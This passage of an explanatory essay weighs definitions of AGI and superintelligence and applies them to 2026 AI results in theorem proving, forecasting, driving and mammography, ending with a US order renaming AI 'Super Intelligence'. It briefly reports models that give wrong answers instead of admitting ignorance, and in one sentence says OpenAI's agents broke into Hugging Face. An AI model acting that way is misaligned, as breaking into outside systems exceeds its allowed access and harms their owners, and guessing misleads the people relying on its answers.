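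The same summary rates AlphaGo as superhuman, but *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts it one level lower in an adapted copy of the scale. The lower rating fits the wording "outperforms 100% of humans" better, since Lee Sedol won a game against AlphaGo. That condition is so strict that KataGo would have failed it in early 2023 because of Kellin Pelrine's wins, although it could beat almost every other player in the world.

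### Two definitions without a human comparator

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute measure of intelligence that would work for people, dogs, flies and robots. IQ compares a person with a group. Under the original formula, a ten-year-old who performs like a normal twelve-year-old has an IQ of 12/10 × 100, or 120. They decided against this kind of measure because one machine can be many orders of magnitude better than another, and the group would change with every new model.

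Their informal definition of intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

The agent, π, is anything that receives information and rewards and chooses actions. An environment, μ, is anything the agent might have to deal with, such as a maze or a game. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so it is larger for more complicated environments. An agent's intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards in every environment that a computer could simulate, where each extra digit in an environment's shortest program halves how much that environment counts.

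Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 2, 3 and 5 digits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earned the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others would score 0.25. An agent that earned 0.8 in all three would score 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.025, or 0.325. Real specialists do far worse. Chess has a tiny weight because describing its rules takes a fairly long program, and Deep Blue would earn almost nothing in other environments.

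A calculator also does badly. Legg and Hutter point out that some intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic tasks, which people once considered hallmarks of human intelligence. These tasks are so easy for a machine that its success at them is not useful evidence of its intelligence. Under the formula, a calculator would do well only in environments that happened to enter sums on its keys and reward right answers. It can't learn from rewards, so in other environments it would do no better than something that ignored what was happening.

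Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that a computer can only approach the true value, so turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. The length of each description also depends on the programming language used.

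Another objection concerns the weights, which Legg and Hutter justify by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. Even someone who accepts Occam's razor as a guide to what to believe might doubt that it should decide which achievements count. The formula gives success in a simple maze vastly more weight than success in running a hospital. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the range of environments too broad could limit it to tasks of present and future human interest. That would be more practical, but someone would have to decide what interests people, and the measure would lose much of its independence from human judgment.

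François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, proposed a definition in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* quotes him as defining intelligence as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the system's makers built in, how much experience it has had, and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. Chollet left out skill itself because, he argued, developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task with enough programming or training data.

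A calculator has no intelligence by Chollet's definition, because its makers built in all of its skill at arithmetic and it never acquires more. Hauser's argument that a calculator thinks because it calculates would not change this, since Chollet gives no credit for built-in abilities.

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure how well a system acquires skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. People find them fairly easy. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles. The competition limited entrants' computing power, and the result is a year old, so it is a poor guide to what the largest models can do now.

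### Three proposals from 2026

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, want to replace the single verdict on an AI system with a profile of its abilities. They divide human thinking into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma in the United States. They would then report what percentage of those adults the system beat on each faculty. The researchers chose this group because real work depends on knowledge that most people acquire through schooling. The choice also raises the standard, since many adults around the world left school earlier.

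A system above the median on all ten faculties would match the thinking of at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it. Even the second system might not beat the best people, since a sample of 1,000 typical adults might contain no professional mathematicians. Burnell and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the full range of human ability from such a sample. They considered requiring a system to beat the top score, but that score depends heavily on who is in the sample.

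They would test a whole system, including any tools its makers have built in. They admit that this has an odd consequence, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. To partly correct for this, they would give the human participants the same tools. The larger obstacle is that several of the faculties, such as attention and social cognition, do not have good tests yet.

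Genewein and colleagues, from the same laboratory, use AGI for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and set a much higher bar for superintelligence than Good or Bostrom did. They compare the machine with a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The machine must reliably outperform such groups on virtually every task, perhaps ten times faster. At that speed, it would do better in one year than 30,000 experts could with 300,000 person-years of work.

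A machine that far surpassed every individual at everything would meet Good's definition but could still fall short of this one. The comparison would often be between two groups, though, because a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies of a program working together. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a machine superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improved its results. They rejected this definition partly because it could be even harder to meet, since people might still contribute something long after the machine had overtaken them.

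The third proposal comes from Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also learn useful tasks humans can't do. They reject human performance as the target for progress. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. In their view, people think their own intelligence is general only because they don't notice the many tasks they are bad at.

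Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but every machine has the same limits, so this is an argument against calling anything general.

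They also cite a theorem that no learning method is best for every problem, and conclude that definitions like Legg and Hutter's are impossible to meet. The theorem supports this conclusion less than they suggest, because it gives all problems equal weight. The Legg–Hutter score gives simple problems far more weight, so some agents can score much better than others.

The definition also still requires a comparison with humans, because testers can't tell whether a system has learned to exceed humans without knowing how well humans do. And its measure, the speed of learning, needs a unit. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to beating the version of AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol in about three days, much faster than anyone could learn Go. But it played 4.9 million games against itself in that time, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. Measured by the number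 of games, which is closer to what Chollet wanted to measure, it learned very slowly.

### A calculator, a chess program and a general model

The table applies six of these definitions to a pocket calculator, to Stockfish and to the leading general-purpose AI models of 2026.

| Definition | Calculator | Stockfish | General model of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's and Bostrom's: far better than any person at (practically) everything | No | No | No |
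| Koza's eight criteria for human-competitive results | Yes, if read literally | Yes | Yes |
| The levels of Morris and colleagues | Level 0, No AI | Level 5, Superhuman (narrow) | Level 1 or 2 (general) |
| Legg and Hutter's score | Very low | Very low | Higher, but unknown |
| Chollet's efficiency at acquiring skills | None | None | Some |
| The superintelligence of Genewein and colleagues | No | No | No |

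Stockfish reaches the top level under one definition and scores almost nothing under two others. Morris and colleagues judge a narrow system only on the task it was made for, so Stockfish is rated on chess alone. The Legg–Hutter score adds up rewards from every environment, and Stockfish earns them in hardly any. Chollet's definition measures how quickly a system learns something new, and Stockfish couldn't learn another game, such as draughts, unless programmers rewrote it.

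The answers for the calculator and Stockfish are similar in every row except the one for the levels. They would be similar there too if Morris and colleagues counted calculator software as AI.

The general models satisfy Koza's criteria easily, because one good result is enough. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-constructed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof would also meet the stricter criteria of 2026 once a journal published it. Good's and Bostrom's definitions require the same model to be far ahead of humans in practically every field, so a model can be well past human-competitive in mathematics without being a superintelligence.

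The level of the general models is uncertain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports that they are at level 1 of the scale, Emerging AGI. In June 2026 Genewein and colleagues likewise considered current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for level 2, their own definition of AGI. In September OpenAI suggested that its Astra model might mark the arrival of AGI, which implies a higher rating. Someone who agreed with OpenAI about every test result could still disagree about the level, because the scale does not specify which tasks a general system must be able to do.

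### Which humans?

A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that these unstated choices largely determine whether a machine meets the definition, and that the people who make them often have an interest in the result.

One reply is to state the choices, as Burnell and colleagues do when they specify adults with an upper secondary education. This works, but testing a representative sample on every cognitive faculty costs far more than using a published baseline.

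Genewein and colleagues instead treat intelligence as a continuum, with superintelligence so far above the median human that neither point needs an exact location. That is precise enough for their purpose, discussing how AI might get from one to the other. It would not settle whether a particular machine was superintelligent, because there is an enormous gap between Good's standard of comparison, a single person, and theirs, tens of thousands of experts over a decade.

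### One word for many dimensions

Calling a system superhuman also reduces many measurements to one word. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of models from 2024 that could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". The comparison with people also depends on whether cost is counted. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5% of a set of ARC puzzles, but it made 1,024 attempts at each one and cost roughly $3,000 a puzzle, while a person could solve one for about $5.

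*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects "AGI" as too vague and recommends tracking specific dangerous capabilities instead, such as expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It argues that a system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes. Yet it keeps "superintelligence" for systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. This is consistent, because if a machine were far ahead of humans at everything, it would hardly matter which of its abilities was strongest. A single word is most misleading for machines that are better than humans at some things and worse at others, which includes every machine so far.

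The profile that Burnell and colleagues propose is more detailed than a single verdict and shorter than a list of thousands of scores. It still omits some variation, since a system with a high percentile for reasoning could be excellent at logic but poor at judging causes.

### Vallor's objection

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman" even when its user has specified all of this. *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024) distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from being superhuman, which she takes to mean being more than human. She argues that AI systems have no consciousness and cannot feel pain, joy or love, so a system that solves problems faster than we do is still much less than a person. In her view, calling it superhuman implies that being human amounts to solving problems, and we lose sight of the things about ourselves that we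 care about most.

At a conference in September 2023, Vallor put this to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who often warns about losing control of superhuman AI. Bengio asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations. Vallor was asking about existing systems that people already called superhuman, and what a future machine might do is no reason to use that word for them. Bengio's reply would be reasonable if she had claimed that machines could never have minds.

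She also criticises OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because it measures intelligence by what employers pay for. Under this definition, comforting a friend would count only if someone were paid to do it.

A better reply to Vallor is that "superhuman" has long had a milder sense, beyond normal human power, which implies nothing about what a person is. People can call a calculator superhuman at arithmetic without thinking it is more than human. Some of the broader definitions also cover more than she fears. Bostrom's includes general wisdom and social skills, and Burnell and colleagues count social cognition among their ten faculties. Vallor could answer that both consider only what a machine does, so a machine that said the right thing at a funeral but felt nothing would meet them. Jefferson made the same complaint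 in 1949 about machines that might write sonnets.

Vallor's objection is strongest when speakers don't name a task. Anyone can check the claim that a machine is "superhuman at chess" against its results, but some listeners will take "superhuman AI" to mean a higher kind of being. Vallor argues that the phrase makes people think less of themselves, but she doesn't measure whether it does. The history of calculation gives some reason to expect the reverse. As machines took over arithmetic, people decided that sums had never been the important part of being human, which was unfair to those who still did them for a living.

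## Applying the label to the AI systems of 2026

By the end of 2026 there was good evidence of how AI systems compare with people at four tasks: proving theorems, forecasting events, driving cars and screening for breast cancer. "Superhuman" means something different for each task, because the people the systems are compared with range from ordinary motorists to everyone who has ever worked on a famous problem.

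### Mathematics

There are 25 prime numbers up to 100, and primes become rarer as numbers get bigger. A standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. For one million it gives 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed what is now called the Riemann hypothesis, which puts a tight limit on such errors. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate for one million can be off by at most about 550, and the estimate for 100 million by only about 13 times as much. A computer can check the error for one million by counting primes, but the hypothesis also covers every larger number. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that held only if the hypothesis was true.

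On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. They had confirmed that it proved the real Riemann hypothesis, not an easier statement with the same name, and several separately written programs had checked the steps. Two of those programs come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

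The comparison here is with everyone who had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, none of whom had succeeded. The nearest human rival was Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI on a draft of more than 900 pages. He released it unfinished on the same day, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that readers found problems in it within hours.

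But Claude worked with a mathematician, Levent Alpöge. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that had worked together in a much simpler setting, and guided Claude to a version of the problem where they might work again. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He expected other mathematicians to be most astonished by Claude's suggestion to repeat one step of the argument √X times in a row for numbers up to X. For numbers up to a million, that would be a thousand repetitions.

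In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have done this on its own. Alpöge's account confirms that he chose the direction, but it can't show what Claude would have managed without him. Marcus writes that the work took months, but Alpöge's timeline of the main advances covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

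Another result from that autumn is better evidence of what AI can do with less help. A ring-shaped ripple moving inwards on a pond throws up a sharp peak when it reaches the centre, but only for an instant. The local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, implies that waves in general can focus very intensely only for a short time. Three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that an OpenAI model proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, using a new auxiliary equation, and that a Lean version followed a day later. OpenAI presented the proof as the work of AI.

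It is often hard to tell how much people contributed to an AI system's result. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, asks what counts as an AI discovery when OpenAI's agents take 88 hours to reach a solution but draw on earlier human research. Every mathematician draws on earlier research, so this alone is no reason to deny a machine credit. It matters more whether somebody told the machine which approach to try. On 6 October OpenAI released proofs about hundreds of open problems. Only ten came with the instructions OpenAI had given the model, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*.

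The same release gives some idea of how often the model fails. OpenAI set it about 4,000 open problems, reported results on 372 of them, and counted 63% of those, about 234, as full solutions. So the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it tried. People had solved none of them, since open problems are by definition unsolved. A list of open problems leaves out everything people have already proved, so a machine can't do worse than people on it. To find out whether AI is better at mathematics generally, someone would also have to test it on problems that people have solved, without letting it see their solutions.

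AI has made slower progress on some problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, uses the search for elliptic curves of high rank as an example of AI's current limits. Elliptic curves are equations, and a curve's rank measures how rich a supply of whole-number and fractional solutions it has. Searches that used AI raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, but they relied on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered twenty years earlier.

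Mathematicians also want to learn from a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, who said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between existing fields. Alpöge published the Lean code without a paper. He first said a paper would take more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking. The real figure is 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument a great deal.

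Yates believes that AI has overtaken humans in mathematics. The claim is fair for proving theorems, given the autumn's results, even though a person guided the most famous of them. There is much less evidence that AI is better than the best mathematicians at explaining a proof or deciding what is worth proving.

### Forecasting

Few people expected the Riemann proof. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous set that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz reports that Claude, when asked about a 40-day window, put the chance at 0.05%.

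Researchers compare forecasters over many questions because one surprising outcome can't show who forecasts better. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if it happens and (0 − 0.8)², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Lower average scores are better. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives scores from October 2025 of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the model GPT-4.5, which was already ahead of the average member of the public.

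AI then improved quickly. In spring 2026 a bot built on a Claude model came 33rd in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. That put it in the top 3% of 1,130 entrants, but in the bottom half of the 54 who answered most of the questions. In September AI systems took the top two places, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that no AI had won before.

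The winner of a contest as large as the Cup has usually been lucky as well as skilful. Metaculus, the website that runs the Cup, also compares teams, so the result depends less on one entrant's luck. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

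In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from another test. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, questions what part of that test measures. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters can see the current market price. If the price implies a 70% chance, a forecaster who answers 70% will do as well as the market. Of the forecasters with enough answers to judge, 442 did worse than the market, and none did clearly better. The two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median. On these questions, AI and the superforecasters may have been level partly because neither could improve on a price they had both seen.

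The best AI forecasters are superhuman compared with the general public and almost any individual, but not compared with ten professionals working together.

### Driving

Driverless cars are usually compared with ordinary drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven by June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that the cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

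That is strong evidence that the cars are superhuman by this measure. But many human crashes happen because the driver is drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and a machine can avoid those crashes without being especially good at driving. We can't tell from this figure whether the cars are safer than a careful, sober professional driver.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a section closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), the company had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which had no fix yet.

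These events barely affect the 82% figure, because nobody was hurt, but they suggest that the cars can fail in situations most drivers would understand at once, such as a row of police cars blocking the road. KataGo, too, was much better than people on average but helpless in a situation it had rarely met. Several cars may have entered the same closure because cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas people tend to make different ones. Meanwhile, Waymo's cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

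### Breast screening

A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it, as is usual in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

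The trial showed that radiologists with AI were better than radiologists without it. People sometimes cite results like these as evidence that AI reads scans better than doctors do, but the trial did not test that, because both groups had radiologists. Testing the AI alone would have required a third group whose mammograms no radiologist read. The AI alone might have done better than the doctors, or it might have missed cancers that they would have caught.

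Finding more cancers is also only part of the purpose of screening, since some would never have caused harm. A better sign of benefit would be fewer cancers appearing between screenings. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### An uneven capability profile

Waymo's software only drives and the Swedish system only reads mammograms, so nobody expects either to be good at anything else. People do expect a general model that is good at one task to be good at others, and are often surprised to find that it isn't. Many people call a model's abilities "jagged" when it is very good at some tasks but poor at others that people find easier.

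One weakness of some leading models is that they often guess when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and, among those a model fails to answer correctly, measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, a model that answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly would give a wrong answer to about 24 of the other 40 and decline to answer about 16. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), also from the firm, put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but only 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Not all leading models have this weakness, and a model's rank on other tests is a poor guide to whether it does.

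Models can also be worse at judging research than at doing it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) tested newer models, and they did no better. With only 92 pairs, a score slightly below 50% could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that these models matched people.

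### Placing models on a scale of human expertise

A 2026 study by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to express a model's ability as a level of human expertise. It built on a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that places models and tests on one scale. The method rates a test as hard if most models do badly on it, and rates a model highly if it does well on hard tests. The Lab treated groups of people as models, using human scores published by other researchers.

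| Group or model | Score on the scale |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

By this reckoning, models passed the average human in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. The Lab forecast that they would match the top performers by October 2027. In mathematics they seem to have reached that level sooner, given what they proved in the autumn of 2026.

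The human scores are unreliable because most groups had only two to four of them, and on one mathematics test a single doctoral student represented all skilled generalists. The ranking also depends on which tests the Lab included. It left out 8 of 38, mostly tests of common sense. With those put back, the average human ranked above the domain experts, because the method judges a test's difficulty by how models perform on it. Ordinary people had mostly taken the common-sense tests, which models used to fail, so the method rated these people highly. Experts had mostly taken science tests, which are hard for people too.

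A single scale works better for people than for models. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly say what happens when you tip over a cup. The Lab notes that models often solve the harder problem but fail the easier one.

One reader objected that the claims were clearly false, because average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts all still had jobs. The Lab replied that it had never claimed models could replace these people. Real experts had taken the same tests, with limited time, and scored lower than the models. Real work involves ambiguity, other people and months-long projects, which the tests deliberately leave out.

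The reply is right about what the tests measure, but the name "domain expert" can lead readers to assume that a model has an expert's other abilities too, the same problem as with GPT-4 and the bar exam. The objection also has a weakness, because employers take time to change how they work, some jobs legally require a person, and most jobs combine many tasks. An accountant could keep a job for years after a machine became better at nine-tenths of it, because someone still has to do the rest. Continued employment is therefore good evidence that AI can't yet replace whole jobs cheaply, but weak evidence about any particular skill.

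### Has superhuman intelligence arrived?

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, believes society may have entered an era of AGI without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*). He thinks most people have got used to abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years ago. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman, the chief executive, went further in July and claimed that the singularity had arrived. The singularity is the point at which machines smarter than people start to change the world faster than anyone can follow. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but an expert told Fortune that this did not prove Altman's claim.

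*Superintelligence is already here, today*, an essay on the website bedwards, makes a better case. It argues that most people a hundred years ago would have counted fast calculation and a good memory as part of intelligence. When computers surpassed us at both, we reserved the word for what they still couldn't do, such as reasoning and using language. Machines can now do much of that too. If we had kept the old meaning, we would have called them superhumanly intelligent long ago. The essay uses this shift, known as the AI effect, as evidence that the threshold keeps moving.

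The Riemann hypothesis is a useful test of this argument because people chose it in advance, and anyone who agreed to it then would find it awkward to dismiss the result now. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He added that after earlier results, one could still ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

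The breadth of the best models' abilities strengthens the case for the label. OpenAI's October release covered most of the main areas of mathematics, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. No mathematician could do research in so many fields at once, let alone at that price. The best models can also program, translate and forecast, and it is hard to think of anyone who can do as many difficult things as well as they can.

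The case against calling the AI systems of 2026 superintelligent starts from the usual meaning of the word. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes superintelligence as exceeding the best humans "across nearly all cognitive domains". A system that only ties with a team of professional forecasters and is much worse than people at judging research proposals doesn't meet this definition. Strong results on other tasks, such as proving theorems, don't change that, because the definition allows only a few weak ones.

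Marcus gives a reason to expect weak results to persist. A program can check a proof in Lean step by step, so a model can try an idea, find out whether it works and try again. Mathematicians have also spent years writing Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that such proofs can build on. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Williams suggests that we could end up with AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. The evidence from 2026 mostly fits this. AI was furthest ahead in mathematics, where checking is quick. It was about level in forecasting, where the answer may take months to arrive, and behind at judging research proposals, where the only answer key is expert opinion.

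Marcus also compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, as a feat of brute force that didn't carry over to much else. That comparison is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that people also use to write letters and fix software.

Marcus's last argument is that if AGI had arrived, the proof would not have needed a mathematician's guidance. This is too high a standard for AGI, since doctoral students need guidance from their supervisors and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The argument is much better against the claim that superintelligence has arrived, because an ultraintelligent machine, as Good defined it, would have been better than Alpöge at seeing which two ideas to combine.

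## The 2026 order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", and what the law counts as AI

Researchers disagree about whether any existing machine is a superintelligence, but the US government now uses nearly the same word for every AI system. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI".

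### What the order changes

The order covers new agency communications, including letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy papers. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that it applies only as far as the law permits, and that agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts or other historical documents. Statutes also keep their wording. Silverman (2026) writes in *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"* that a president has broad authority over how agencies communicate but cannot override a law passed by Congress.

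The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence for Congress to enact. He was to recommend whether it should replace the existing definition of AI, and what other laws and policies would have to change. The deadline was 28 November, but it is unclear whether he had submitted a proposal by early December.

On 27 October, Trump promised to go further, writing on Truth Social that the government would soon be "officially BANNING" the term AI in all relevant documents "and everything else". EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) notes that the post gave no date or means of enforcement. The September order binds only the executive branch, so companies, researchers and journalists can still use "AI".

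### Testing the legal definition

Until Congress acts, the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already counts as AI. That definition, at *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, comes from an Act that the U.S. Code dates to 1 January 2021, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The definition describes AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people have set, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It also describes AI systems as using input from machines and people to perceive their environment, turn what they perceive into models by automated analysis, and use those models to come up with options for information or action.

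The table applies each part to a pocket calculator, a spam filter that learns from examples, and a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models).

| Part of the definition | Calculator | Spam filter | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine-based system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has objectives that people set | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence an environment | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
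| Perceives an environment | Doubtful | Yes, if reading email counts | Yes, if reading text and pictures counts |
| Turns what it perceives into a model automatically | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the model to come up with options | No | Yes | Yes |

A calculator probably falls outside the definition. When it multiplies 13 by 17, it displays the answer, 221, which is not a prediction, a recommendation or a decision in the usual sense of those words. It takes input from a person through key presses, but it follows a procedure that its makers built in and does not build a model of anything from that input.

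The spam filter's model, in the sense of the definition, is a table of how often words appear in messages that users have marked as junk or wanted. Suppose users have marked 1,000 of each, and the word "prize" appears in 400 of the junk messages and 20 of the wanted ones. If junk and wanted mail are equally common, a new message containing "prize" has a 400/420 chance of being junk, or about 95%. A real filter uses its table to combine the evidence from many words and choose between the inbox and the junk folder.

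An older kind of filter blocks any message containing a phrase from a list that someone wrote. It may catch just as much junk, but it does not turn what it perceives into a model, so it is much less likely to count as AI.

A frontier model easily meets the definition. Training on huge amounts of text produces the model, which then uses what it has learned to answer questions, recommend actions or operate other software.

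The definition sets no minimum level of performance. A spam filter that learns but misses half the spam would still be AI in law, and therefore Super Intelligence in a federal report. The order uses the term for a type of machine, whereas most people use it for a level of ability. Bostrom's superintelligence, for example, has to be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

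The definition may cover even simpler devices. Lawyers could disagree about whether its second sentence adds requirements or only describes how AI systems usually work. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) and the law firm Wiley's briefing *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quote only the first sentence. If that sentence is enough, there is a good case that McCarthy's thermostat is AI. It is a machine, a person sets the temperature it aims for, and it decides when to turn on the heating, which influences a real environment. Nothing in the first sentence clearly excludes the thermostat, though a court might well refuse to read the law so literally.

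### The administration's reasons

Trump first made the case for the new name at the United Nations General Assembly, a week before signing the order. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Trump then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", with no option to keep the existing name. "Super" received 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

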